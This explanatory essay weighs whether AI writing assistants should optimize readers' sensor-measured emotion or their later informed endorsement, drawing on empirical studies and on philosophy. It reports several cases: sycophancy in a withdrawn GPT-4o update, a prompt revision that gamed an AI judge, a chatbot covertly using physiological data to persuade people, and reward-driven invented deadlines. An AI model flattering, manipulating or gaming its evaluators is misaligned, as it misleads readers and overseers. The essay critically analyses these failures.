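# Should a writing assistant optimize for measured emotion or for reflective reader endorsement?

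## A writing assistant that learns from readers' reactions

A writing assistant is a program that drafts or revises text its user will show to other people. Most current assistants run on a large language model, which the company offering the assistant adjusts until its drafts do well on some measure of quality. That measure is often based on whether the user keeps a suggestion, deletes it or presses a thumbs-up button. It could instead be based on readers' reactions. A webcam can film their faces while they read, a wristband can record their sweat and pulse, and they can fill in a questionnaire the next day about what they think of the piece.

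Measured emotion is a number that software infers from a reader's face, skin, heart, eyes or brain during reading, as a proxy for what the reader feels. Reflective endorsement is the reader's judgement that it was good to have been moved in that way, reached after the feeling has passed and the reader knows how the text was made. The two will sometimes conflict, because people cry at things they later resent. A company that can collect both has to decide which of them, if either, its assistant should optimize for.

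### Two texts and the people around them

A charity asks an assistant for a fundraising letter after a flood. It wants an action: the reader should give money. Someone else uses the same assistant on a short story about a dying parent, and wants only that people read it. Both texts fail if they leave the reader cold, but there is more than one way to avoid that. The letter can describe one family's ruined house accurately, or it can invent a midnight deadline in the hope that alarm will speed the gift. The accurate description is emotional craft, which arouses feeling by means that fit the subject and that the reader would accept on reflection. The invented deadline is affective exploitation. It arouses feeling because that works on the reader, whether or not it fits the subject or serves the reader. (Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins.)

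The writer who uses the assistant, the reader of the text, and the company that trains and runs the assistant (the operator) all have a stake in the result. The writer usually has a contract with the operator, but the reader, who supplies the reactions, usually doesn't. The charity wants donations this month, while its reader wants to give to causes that will still seem worth it next month. The operator wants subscribers, and it needs a measure it can compute easily for every kind of text. That need can put it in conflict with a paying customer. The author of the story may want the last page to upset readers, but an operator that counts pleasant reactions will record that page as a failure.

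### The feedback loop

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. The writer gives an instruction and the assistant produces one or more drafts.
2. Readers read them. They may be a hired panel or the real recipients.
3. A sensor or a question yields a reaction, and software turns it into a number for the whole text or for each passage.
4. The number selects the next draft, or it changes the model so that later drafts score higher. Then the cycle starts again.

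Meta has run a loop like this on Facebook, using clicks instead of a sensor. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. The team took past ads that differed only in their wording and marked the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) as the better one. They used these pairs to build a scoring model, then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, AdLlama users got a click-through rate 6.7 percent higher than users of an earlier model trained to imitate good ads. AdLlama users also created 18.5 percent more ad variations, which the team reads as a sign of satisfaction.

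Here the advertiser is the writer, the Facebook user is the reader and Meta is the operator. The advertiser chose which variations to run, and the reader contributed to the training only by clicking or not clicking. Charities are a similar case, since Jiang and colleagues list donations among the actions such ads are meant to prompt.

### The signals

Implicit feedback, such as a click, comes from a person's behaviour or body without anyone asking for a judgement. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) applies the term to the facial expressions, tones of voice and head gestures that people give off around others. When someone reads alone, there are five main candidates for implicit feedback.

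- Facial coding starts from a webcam. A neural network rates the strength of expressions such as amusement or sadness in each image. Resting faces differ, so Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, scored each person against that person's own average.
- Electrodermal activity is change in the skin's electrical conductance as a person sweats. Mercado-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Emotion Recognition Using EDA-Graphs*, separate a slow baseline, which drifts with body temperature, hormones and hydration, from rapid bursts that follow a particular stimulus. Only the bursts can say much about a particular sentence.
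- Heart rate comes from electrodes or from a light sensor on the wrist. *Fluctuation in Pupil Size and Spontaneous Blinks Reflect Story Transportation* recounts an experiment by Wallentin and colleagues with a 21-minute recording of Andersen's *Ugly Duckling*. One group rated the story line by line. In a second group, the variability of the heartbeat changed at the points that the first group had rated most arousing.
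- Pupil size comes from an eye tracker, which also records where the reader is looking and so helps to tie a reaction to a passage. Pupils widen with arousal, but they also respond strongly to light.
- EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is harder to arrange outside a laboratory than a webcam or a wristband.

Researchers often reduce emotion to two numbers. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how strongly the body is activated. Santhosh, Pai and Ishimaru (2024) recorded students with a wristband and an eye tracker as they read 14 documents. Their paper, *Toward an Interactive Reading Experience*, divides emotions into four quadrants by valence and arousal. Excitement and joy are high on both scales, anger and fear are high in arousal but low in valence, calm is low in arousal but high in valence,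 and sadness and boredom are low on both.

That scheme already causes trouble for both texts. A reader grieving over the dying parent lands in the same quadrant as a reader who wants to stop reading. An operator that rewards valence pushes the assistant to make the story more cheerful. Jaques and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a sketching program to increase amusement and contentment and reduce sadness. Those goals make sense for cartoon cats but not for a story about a dying parent. Rewarding arousal would suit the charity better, but a high score could reflect either compassion for the family or panic about the deadline. The signals also follow felt emotion only loosely, as Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) found in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* by comparing them with people's own ratings.

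Instead of sensing readers' emotions, a writing assistant can ask about them, and the timing of the question matters. Jheng, Catrysse and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, distinguish measures taken during reading from measures taken afterwards. Their own tool has readers choose an emoji for each sentence as they go, so readers report a feeling explicitly while they still have it. Reflective endorsement also requires some delay and some knowledge of how the text came about.

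### Reward, proxy and over-optimization

Whatever the number is, training uses it as a reward, the quantity that changes to the model are meant to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the process. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

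Training on human feedback produces too many responses for people to rate them all. Engineers therefore collect a limited set of comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two texts, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then rates the responses. Its rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. A training loop that uses measured emotion relies on several proxies. The reward model predicts the sensor reading, the reading stands for a feeling, and in the charity's case the feeling stands for a gift. Feelings can also fail to predict gifts. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which more emotional language in charity conversations changed people's empathy and trust but did not consistently change what they gave.

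Over-optimization means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stood for stops rising or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it. Human ratings cost too much for the purpose, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized a language model against the small ones. The small models' scores went on climbing. The large model's score rose and then fell. When the method was to generate many responses and keep the best-scoring one, the true score followed

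$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the distance that optimization has moved the output from the original model's (the square root of a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the quality of the proxy. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Beyond $d = \alpha/\beta$ the result is worse than if nobody had optimized at all. With reinforcement learning the penalty term contains $\log d$ instead of $d$, but the curve has the same rise and fall.

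Noise in the proxy does not by itself explain the fall in quality. Suppose that a sensor reading equals the true feeling plus random error, and that the two vary equally and follow bell curves. A draft that scores two points above average is then one point better on average, and the other point is error. A higher score still tends to mean a better draft. For quality to drop, the proxy must have another flaw, such as rewarding a kind of text that raises the reading but makes the writing worse. A noisy wristband is therefore less worrying than one that responds to false alarms as strongly as to grief. Some errors do no harm. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is off by the same amount for every text still ranks the texts correctly.

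How far an operator can safely optimize against a proxy also depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the attainable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the attainable improvement by only about 40 percent. Meta can use clicks from a whole platform, while Jaques and colleagues had the facial reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh data slows over-optimization, but with smaller gains each time. Aouad and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a large model in place of human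 judges, so an operator cannot use their curves to find a safe setting for real readers.

Ratings that users give in the moment can also distort training, even when no sensor is involved. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and fuel their anger. Users in small-scale tests had liked the update, though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

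### What the operator does with the number

The mildest use of readers' reactions is to show them to the writer. Superhuman's *Reader Reactions user guide* describes a feature that does this for Grammarly subscribers, using a model to simulate the reader instead of sensors or actual readers. The writer names a target reader, such as a manager or a client, and the software predicts what that person will take away, what questions will remain and what may confuse them, then offers revisions. Santhosh and colleagues built a display that does use sensors, with a gauge for engagement and an emoji for emotion, but it is shown to the reader. If it were shown to the writer instead, it would serve as advice, and a writer who intended a sad ending could be pleased to see valence fall on the last page.

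Selecting among drafts takes at least part of that judgement away from the writer. The assistant writes several versions and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest. The model does not change, and it could have written any of these drafts anyway. This limits the damage, but less so as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to include rare drafts that the scorer overrates. If the model invents a deadline in one fundraising letter out of a thousand, and deadlines sharply raise readers' skin conductance, a charity that generates a thousand letters and keeps the highest-scoring one will probably choose a letter with an invented deadline.

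In conversation, an assistant can also use the signal directly to adjust its next message. Wei and colleagues had a chatbot argue against the opinions of 24 people in virtual-reality headsets, and in some conversations gave it their heart rate and pupil size without telling them. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. In those conversations it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the study doesn't show how much the readings themselves contributed.

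Training has the widest effect, because the model learns whatever raised the score and applies it even in the drafts of writers who never asked for it. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes extending training to brain recordings, under the name "reinforcement learning from human brain". An operator can also get a lasting effect without retraining by revising the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Wahi reports one such revision that raised an automated judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new instructions had incorporated vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the model was no more precise at finding defects, which was its actual task.

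### Three answers

Some people think the operator should optimize measured emotion, because readers' faces and bodies show a text's effect before they have formed an opinion about it. Others think the target should be reflective endorsement, so that a text counts as good when the people it moved are later glad, with full knowledge, that it moved them in that way. A third view is that the operator should not set a target for readers' feelings, and that the assistant should help the writer achieve whatever effect they have chosen.

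## The case for optimizing measured emotion

A joke that makes nobody laugh has failed, even if everyone agrees that it was cleverly built. People who want an operator to optimize measured emotion think that a good deal of writing works like this. The story about the dying parent is meant to move its readers, and so, in part, is the charity's letter. One reason to use sensors is that a bodily reaction comes while the reader is still on or near the sentence that caused it. A questionnaire at the end of the story gives only one verdict on the whole, so the author has to guess which page was responsible. The delay before a reaction depends on the sensor. *Toward Emotion-Aware AI Agents*, Ziyu Wei's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives typical delays of 0.1 to 1 second for EEG, 0.3 to 1 second for the face and voice, 1 to 5 seconds for skin conductance and 10 seconds to a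 minute for heart-rate variability. Someone who reads four words a second will have read up to 20 more words before the skin responds, and 40 to 240 more before heart-rate variability does. EEG and facial coding could therefore identify the sentence that caused a reaction, while heart-rate variability can only identify the passage or page.

Reactions also take no effort. The main argument of *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* is that people already scowl and raise their eyebrows at machines, so a machine can learn from these reactions without any extra work from them. Ratings are scarce by comparison. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up. The EMPATHIC team expected a minute of facial reactions to be less informative than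 a minute of deliberate feedback, and perhaps harder to interpret, but the hope is that the greater quantity of reactions makes up for this.

Finally, people explain their own tastes badly. A reader may credit the plot for pleasure that came from the rhythm of the sentences, or praise a novel because they think they should. In Wei's pilot tests, people who saw the emotion scores from their headset tended to revise their own idea of how they felt. (The main studies hid the scores.) Self-reports are evidently easy to influence, though this doesn't show that the headset was right. The argument is also limited, because a reader who can't explain why a story moved them may still know that it did, and can give a simple rating without explaining it.

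### Tolstoy's test

Tolstoy argues in *What Is Art?* (1898) that a work is art if it uses words, sounds or images to make other people feel something its maker has felt. His example is a boy who has met a wolf and tells the story so that his listeners share his fear. The boy may even have invented the wolf, as long as he has felt the fear. Tolstoy calls this process infection, and holds that the stronger the infection, the better the work is as art. He judges separately, by religious standards, whether the feeling was worth passing on. He is dismissive of critics because he thinks an artist who has infected the audience has left nothing to explain.

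Tolstoy sets three conditions for infection: the feeling must be individual, its expression must be clear, and the artist must be sincere. Sincerity matters most to him. By this he means that the artist feels the emotion and needs to express it, and he thinks audiences resist as soon as they sense that an artist is instead trying to produce an effect on them. A draft that a program has tuned to raise skin conductance is a clear case of trying to produce an effect, so although an engineer could read Tolstoy's account as a specification for a reward, that reading leaves out his most important condition.

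He also denies that agitation is enough. He complains that Gerhart Hauptmann could have conveyed pity for a mistreated girl in his play *Hannele* through a character who feels it. Instead, the theatre goes dark, mournful music plays and her drunken father beats her. The audience mistakes its excitement for aesthetic feeling, and a wristband's readings would not distinguish the two either.

A defender of measured emotion can answer that the writer supplies the sincerity. The author of the story may have lost a parent, and the assistant only helps to make that grief clear on the page. This is a good answer, but it changes the target. Suppose that $w_t$ is the strength of feeling the writer wants to convey at passage $t$, and $m_t$ is the strength that sensors infer from readers there. An assistant that follows Tolstoy should not maximize the total of $m_t$. It should minimize the mismatch,

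$$\sum_t (m_t - w_t)^2,$$

and for that it has to know what the writer feels. The charity's invented deadline fails this test however well it scores, because nobody at the charity feels the alarm that it spreads.

### Sketches that made people smile

Jaques and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and Google Brain, ran the founding experiment in 2018. They believed they were the first to improve a generative model with implicit social feedback. They used drawings, partly because early tests had shown that people's faces react to them.

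1. Sketch RNN, a neural network that had learned from people's doodles, turns a list of 128 numbers into a drawing of a cat, a crab or some other object. The team fed it random lists and showed the resulting 334 drawings to the 28 viewers in a web app.
2. Facial coding gave each drawing a value, based on how much amusement, contentment, concentration and sadness the viewers showed.
3. A second network, the value model, served as the reward model and learned to predict the value from the 128 numbers.
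4. A third network, the generator, learned to alter a random list so that the predicted value went up. A gate controlled how heavily it altered the original list.

To decide which expressions to reward, the team asked seven people in a pilot study to rate 30 sketches while the webcam ran. Ratings of quality rose with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and fell with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The reward for facial expressions therefore depended on people's stated opinions of the sketches.

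Two double-blind tests followed, in which people saw drawings from the original model and the trained one in random order. In a test with 76 people and 536 sketches, the trained model's drawings produced significantly more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. In the other test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches, preferring the trained model's drawing 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or 62 percent of the time for the trained model. The team reports a p-value below 0.0001, which somewhat overstates the certainty because the binomial test treats every choice as independent, and each person made nearly 60 of them. Still, the team used only a few hundred drawings and some webcams to train a model whose work people said they liked better, and this is the best result that advocates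 of measured emotion have.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledged several problems with using facial expressions as feedback. One person smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. People also smiled at the mere idea of an AI that draws, and at their own faces on the screen. Earlier research had found that people smile when they are frustrated, too. The more sketches a person had seen, the sadder they looked and the less they concentrated. This would matter a great deal in a long text, since an assistant that penalized sad faces would rate the last chapter of a novel lower partly because it came last.

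The trained model drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. These may be better drawings of cats, or people may just smile back at a smiling cat, even if the drawing is no better. The preference test can't separate the two explanations, because people may also prefer a friendly cat. The rhinoceros drawings suggest real improvement, since the original model often drew things that didn't look like a rhinoceros, and the trained one drew recognizable animals. A writing assistant's score would likewise go up whether it learned to write more clearly or to end everything on a heart-warming line.

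The paper also argues, on safety grounds, that an AI that seeks the satisfaction people express will be less likely to act against their interests. That depends on how closely what people express matches their interests, and the person beaming at a scribble is a small example of a mismatch.

### Brain signals from readers and writers

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) trained a language model on preferences inferred from EEG. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading roughly 400 sentences from film reviews. A decoder built on the language model Llama 3 used the words of each sentence and the reader's brain activity at each word to predict which of two sentences was "preferred". It was right 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent for a decoder given only the words. When the researchers replaced the EEG with random noise, accuracy fell to 75.4 percent,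 which suggests that the recordings contained useful information.

They then used the EEG decoder's outputs to train GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, to write film reviews. An AI judge compared its reviews with those of models trained on human ratings or on the text-only decoder's outputs. The EEG-trained model did about as well as the others or slightly better, so little of the EEG decoder's advantage carried over to the writing.

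However, "preferred" has an unusual meaning here. A sentence counted as preferred if it was a positive review and the other was neutral or negative. The readers' task was to identify which kind each sentence was, and nobody asked them which ones they liked. The experiment shows that EEG can help a program tell praise from criticism, but the decoder would not detect that a reader loved a harsh review. GPT-2 therefore learned to produce praise. Given the start of a review that asked whether anyone really needs a 77-minute film to make its point, the trained model answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the film. As training continued, it turned more and more negative openings into positive reviews.

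Wei's system, EmotivChat, measures the person working with the assistant instead of the eventual reader. A 14-electrode consumer headset records EEG, and the manufacturer's software converts it by an undisclosed method into scores for excitement, interest and stress. The system uses these scores to select prewritten instructions for the AI, without training any model.

In the first of two studies, 31 people each designed a chair and a lamp with an image generator, using the adaptive system for only one of them. After each image, the system compared the person's excitement over five seconds with their excitement in the previous round. If excitement had gone up by a tenth, the system refined the image. Otherwise it usually began a new one. A very high or low interest score could override this rule. People rated the adaptive system's images half a point higher on a ten-point scale, with a 95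 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.91. They also felt that the adaptive system understood them better.

The adaptive system did not raise measured excitement, which depended mainly on whether the session came first or second. The benefit appeared only in what people said, and it may not have come from the EEG. Participants praised the continuity of the adaptive system, which could keep an image and build on it, while the control system followed one fixed routine. A control that refined images at random, or whenever the user pressed a button, would have shown how much the headset added.

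The effect on text was weaker. In the second study, 29 people brainstormed about working from home in two three-minute sessions. The assistant listed their ideas so far and added a comment that depended on their stress in the ten seconds after its last reply. It offered sympathy and a structured hint if stress had risen, and a light challenge if it had fallen. People felt they worked better as a team with the adaptive version, but their stress was no steadier, their ideas changed little, and some found the hints abrupt. Wei suggests that the signal changed only the tone of a nudge in the text task, whereas it changed what people saw next in the image task. Both studies also had fewer than the 34 participants required by the thesis's own calculation.

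Other recent attempts with EEG have used images or ready-made answers. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that brain activity predicted people's satisfaction with generated images, and uses the prediction to adjust later images without retraining the model. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* recorded EEG from 21 people as they compared answers from models that handle both images and text. The recordings seemed to contain some information about which answer people preferred, but adding them to existing reward models has not yet improved their accuracy.

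### Eye movements as a reward

Eye trackers are less intrusive than electrode caps, and researchers have more recordings from them. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025) presented GazeReward, which adds eye-tracking features to reward models for chatbot answers. With the best of several configurations, the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 rose from 65.5 to 71.5 percent on one set of comparisons (416 test pairs) and from 53.3 to 62.4 percent on another (364 pairs).

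However, a separate model predicted from the text how long people would dwell on each word, and the reward model received these predictions rather than eye-tracking recordings of people reading the answers. The predictions can't contain anything about a particular reader's response, since they come from the same words the reward model already had. They may have helped by passing on what the gaze model had learned from earlier readers. If so, an operator could record a panel of readers once and never track a customer's eyes. But the team did not test whether a language model trained with this reward model would write better.

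Chang and colleagues took that further step with real behaviour. As 59 people questioned chatbots about topics from Wikipedia, the researchers recorded them through their own webcams and logged their mouse movements. Reward models given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55 percent of the time. Adding gaze and mouse data raised accuracy to 64 percent. The team then trained eight small language models on the predictions and had an AI judge score the models' answers from 1 to 10.

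| What the training preferences came from | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| People's stated choices | 0.11 |
| Text only | 0.12 |
| Text, gaze and mouse | 0.19 |
| Text and mouse | 0.35 |

Training on behaviour worked better here than training on stated choices, as advocates of implicit feedback would predict, but the most useful signal was mouse movement. Adding gaze made the reward model more accurate but the trained models worse, apparently because they picked up noise in the webcam's estimates. Mouse movement was informative largely because people have to scroll through a long answer, and those who like it tend to read to the end. The stated choices were also at a disadvantage because they carried no measure of confidence, which the training method for the other signals used. The reward model had also learned what mouse movements meant from the stated choices.

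The study closest to the story about the dying parent comes from Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*. They had a language model write short stories while a second model, trained on the eye movements of 107 people, predicted how long a reader would spend on each word. At each step the system ranked possible continuations by

$$S = \log p + w\,g,$$

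where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives to the text, $g$ is the predicted reading time and $w$ is a weight that the user sets. A positive weight favours text that slows readers down, and a negative weight favours text that they get through quickly. Nothing in the method is specific to reading time. If $g$ were predicted arousal, the same formula would favour more arousing stories.

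Twenty-four people then read the stories while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. Their reading times moved in the intended direction, and they found the slow stories harder but rated them about as interesting. For native speakers, word length and familiarity accounted for the whole difference in reading time, so the system had mostly swapped short, common words for long, rare ones. Strong weights ruined the prose. At a weight of 5, one story described its heroine's habit of coming second in a single long hyphenated string. An operator that turned up predicted arousal could get a similar result, with the assistant choosing whichever words raise the prediction most easily.

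### The missing experiment

No study published in 2026 appears to have trained a writing model on readers' facial, skin, heart or brain signals. Chang and colleagues trained models to answer questions, and Säuberli and colleagues steered a model without training it. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) is closer in aim, because it trains a language model to predict how readers will respond to the next part of an unfinished story, for instance with more suspense, and uses those predictions to guide the story. But its evidence about readers comes from ratings, not sensors.

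Donoso's plan for reinforcement learning from brain recordings assumes a decoder that can turn brain activity into a reward, but existing decoders are weak. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow at the front of the brain in 25 people who watched or controlled a game character or a robot arm. They used classifiers to predict from these measurements how well the character or arm was doing. The average F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100 percent, was 67 percent for two levels of performance and 46 percent for three. Decoders trained on some people worked less well on others. Calibrating them with a small sample of a new person's data raised the two-level score by 17 percent and the three-level score by 41 percent, so an operator would probably have to calibrate its decoder for every member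 of a reading panel.

Calibration requires knowing what a good outcome is for that person. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* established this by having 17 participants watch a simulated taxi that earned or lost points, and paying them according to its earnings. The researchers could therefore assume that picking up a passenger was good news for the participants and a crash was bad, and they trained a network to connect facial reactions with these events. The network then improved the taxi's driving using live reactions, and could also help rank a robot's attempts at sorting rubbish.

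The reader of a short story has no such stake. If a reader's face falls on the last page, an operator can't tell from that whether the story succeeded, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. Jaques and colleagues asked for ratings, while Lopez-Cardona and colleagues relied on stated preferences, as did Chang and colleagues. So far, measured emotion has been an easy way to extend people's judgements to cases where nobody asked for them. Its advocates need an experiment in which it does better than the judgements themselves. Researchers could collect both reactions and quick ratings from one group of readers for the same stories, and train one writing model on each. New readers would then compare the models' stories without knowing which model wrote which.

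## The case for optimizing reflective reader endorsement

Researchers have so far needed people's opinions to interpret signals from their faces, eyes and brains. People who favour reflective endorsement therefore think the operator should optimize for opinion directly, specifically the reader's later, informed judgement. They consider a thumbs-up in the moment, like those OpenAI used in its withdrawn update to GPT-4o, too close to a reaction.

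### Wanting to be moved

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) why this second opinion might count for more than the first feeling. Someone who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If they also wish they didn't want cigarettes, they have a second-order desire, a desire about their own desires. Frankfurt was mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that makes them act. He imagines a drug addict who hates his addiction, wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, and sides with the second desire. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him.

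A donor can be in a milder version of this position. At 11:45 p.m. she reads in a letter that gifts after midnight will come too late, gives $50 in a panic, and wishes the next day that she hadn't decided out of panic. Her skin conductance shows how strongly the letter affected her, but not whether she endorsed that effect. On Frankfurt's account, she identifies with her judgement the next day, not with the panic.

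He also describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. Readers of fiction are often like this doctor. They want a horror story to frighten them, but they don't want to run out of the house. So an operator needs to find out separately whether readers are glad they felt something and whether they are glad they acted on it. The story about the dying parent raises only the first question, while the charity's letter raises both.

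A second-order desire is still a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should override the others. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people who reflect are looking for reasons. Once they step back from an impulse and consider whether it gives them a reason to act, she thinks, they can't simply act on it. Their reasons depend on their practical identity, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being someone's mother or a citizen of a certain town. If the donor thinks of herself as a person who helps her neighbours, compassion for the family in the ruined house gives her a reason to donate. Her panic also seemed to give her a reason, but only while she believed the deadline was real.

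Korsgaard's book also supports telling readers how a text was produced. She requires that a moral theory let people go on believing their actions are justified when they fully understand what morality is and why it motivates them. A motive that depends on ignorance of its own origin fails this requirement. She was writing about morality, but the idea extends easily to fundraising letters. A donor who is told that a program picked out the family's ruined kitchen because details like that move people may still be glad it did, since the family really did lose the kitchen. But she loses her reason to hurry if she is told that the program made up the deadline.

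### Judging a story in company

In *The Company We Keep* (1988), the literary critic Wayne Booth argues that nobody can prove a story good or bad from first principles, but that readers don't have to fall back on private taste either. A reader comes away with an impression, compares it with memories of other stories, then tries it out on other readers and changes it in light of what they say. Booth called this process coduction, from Latin words for "together" and "lead". The process never quite finishes, because a new reader can always raise a new objection.

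The book begins with a case from Booth's own university, Chicago. In the early 1960s Paul Moses, a Black member of the teaching staff, told his colleagues that he could no longer teach *Huckleberry Finn* because of the assumptions about Black and white Americans that it passed on to students. Booth and the others were dismayed, and thought Moses had failed to read the novel as literature. About 25 years later, Booth had decided that Moses was doing what a critic ought to do, and he had become more troubled by a book he loved. He could not have learned this from any measurement of his pleasure during his early readings. Booth thinks readers need other people's explanations to find out how a story has affected them, whereas Tolstoy thought that a successful artist leaves critics nothing to explain.

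Booth compares stories to friends, whom people choose for the quality of the time they spend together as well as for any later benefit. A friend can be upsetting and still be good company. Booth wants readers to consider what sort of people they were while reading and what the story led them to hope for. An operator that asked only about consequences, such as whether the donor regrets the gift, would miss the quality of the reading itself. A reader who fills in a questionnaire alone does only the first half of what Booth recommends, because he also wants readers to discuss their judgments with others.

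### Turning endorsement into a number

To use endorsement as a reward, an operator has to decide whom to ask, when to ask them, what to tell them first and how to word the question. Reasonable choices differ somewhat between the letter and the story.

| | Fundraising letter | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Everyone who opened it, including those who gave nothing | Everyone who started it, including those who gave up |
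| When | After the charity has reported what it did with the money | A few days after reading |
| What to tell them | The charity's instruction, the assistant's part in the writing, what the operator rewarded, and any false claim in the letter | The author's instruction, the assistant's part in the writing and what the operator rewarded |
| What to ask | Are you glad that the letter moved you as it did? Are you glad that you acted on it? | Are you glad that the story moved you as it did? |

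If the charity asked only donors, it would miss people who found the letter frightening but had no money to give. Real recipients have the most at stake, but those who resent the letter may not reply, so the operator would probably need a paid panel as a check. Following Booth, the operator could also let some readers discuss the text together and then answer again.

It is hard to tell readers how a text was made without biasing their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In one classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. A charity that says its assistant "chose vivid details" will probably get more favorable answers than one that says its assistant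 "chose details that increase donations", and both statements may be true. At a minimum, the operator rather than the charity should set the wording before any answers come in.

The percentage of readers who endorse a text can also mislead. Suppose that a charity sends each of two letters to 1,000 people. The first moves 300 of them, of whom 270 are later glad and 30 are resentful. The second is so dull that it moves only 20, all of whom are glad. Endorsement is 90 percent for the first letter and 100 percent for the second, so an operator that rewarded the percentage would be training its assistant to write dull letters. It could instead reward

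$$G - \lambda R,$$

where $G$ is the number of glad readers, $R$ is the number of resentful ones, and $\lambda$ is the number of glad readers it takes to make up for one resentful reader. The first letter then wins unless $\lambda$ is above about 8.3. No survey can supply the right value of $\lambda$, since it depends on how bad the operator thinks it is to move people in a way they come to resent.

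### A formal test

Kanwal and Tran avoid that trade-off by making endorsement a condition that an AI system must meet while it maximizes something else. They write about AI systems in general, not writing assistants, but their notation fits the flood letter well. Time runs in steps from 0 to a final step $T$, and five symbols describe the situation at each step $t$.

- $x_t$ is the state of the world, including the person's own circumstances. At the start it includes the flood, the charity's funds and the $50 in the donor's account.
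- $\theta_t$ is what the person prefers. It has several layers, from wants of the moment through practical goals and long-term commitments to values. The donor wants to go to bed, is saving for her rent, sees herself as a careful giver and values helping people. (Kanwal and Tran cite Frankfurt's article in describing the layer of commitments.)
- $b_t$ is what the person believes about the world, such as how soon the charity needs the money.
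- $a_t$ is what the AI does, which here means the text it writes.
- $m_t$ is the interaction structure, or how the designers present the AI's output and collect responses. An email late in the evening with a one-click payment button is one such structure, and a letter with a reply envelope is another.

The text and its presentation affect what the world, the donor's preferences and her beliefs will be at the next step, with some room for chance. The whole history is a trajectory, $\tau$. It passes the test of reflective endorsement if

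$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

Here $\theta_T$ stands for the preferences the person ends up with. $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied the person is with the trajectory when judging it by those preferences, and it is high if they would have preferred some readily available revision of what happened. $J_{\text{refl}}$ is the penalty the test assigns to the trajectory, which here equals $D_{\text{refl}}$. The designers will tolerate dissatisfaction up to $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$. A policy, the AI's rule for choosing what to do, is admissible if dissatisfaction with the resulting trajectory stays within that limit.

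Suppose $T$ falls two weeks after the letter arrives. The operator measures $D_{\text{refl}}$ by asking the donor to rate, from 0 to 10, how much she would have preferred the same letter without the deadline. If she answers 7 and the operator's limit is 2, the operator must reject the policy of inventing deadlines. The honest letter about the ruined house might be compared with a drier version that has a table of damage. If she would hardly have preferred the drier version, the honest letter is within the limit.

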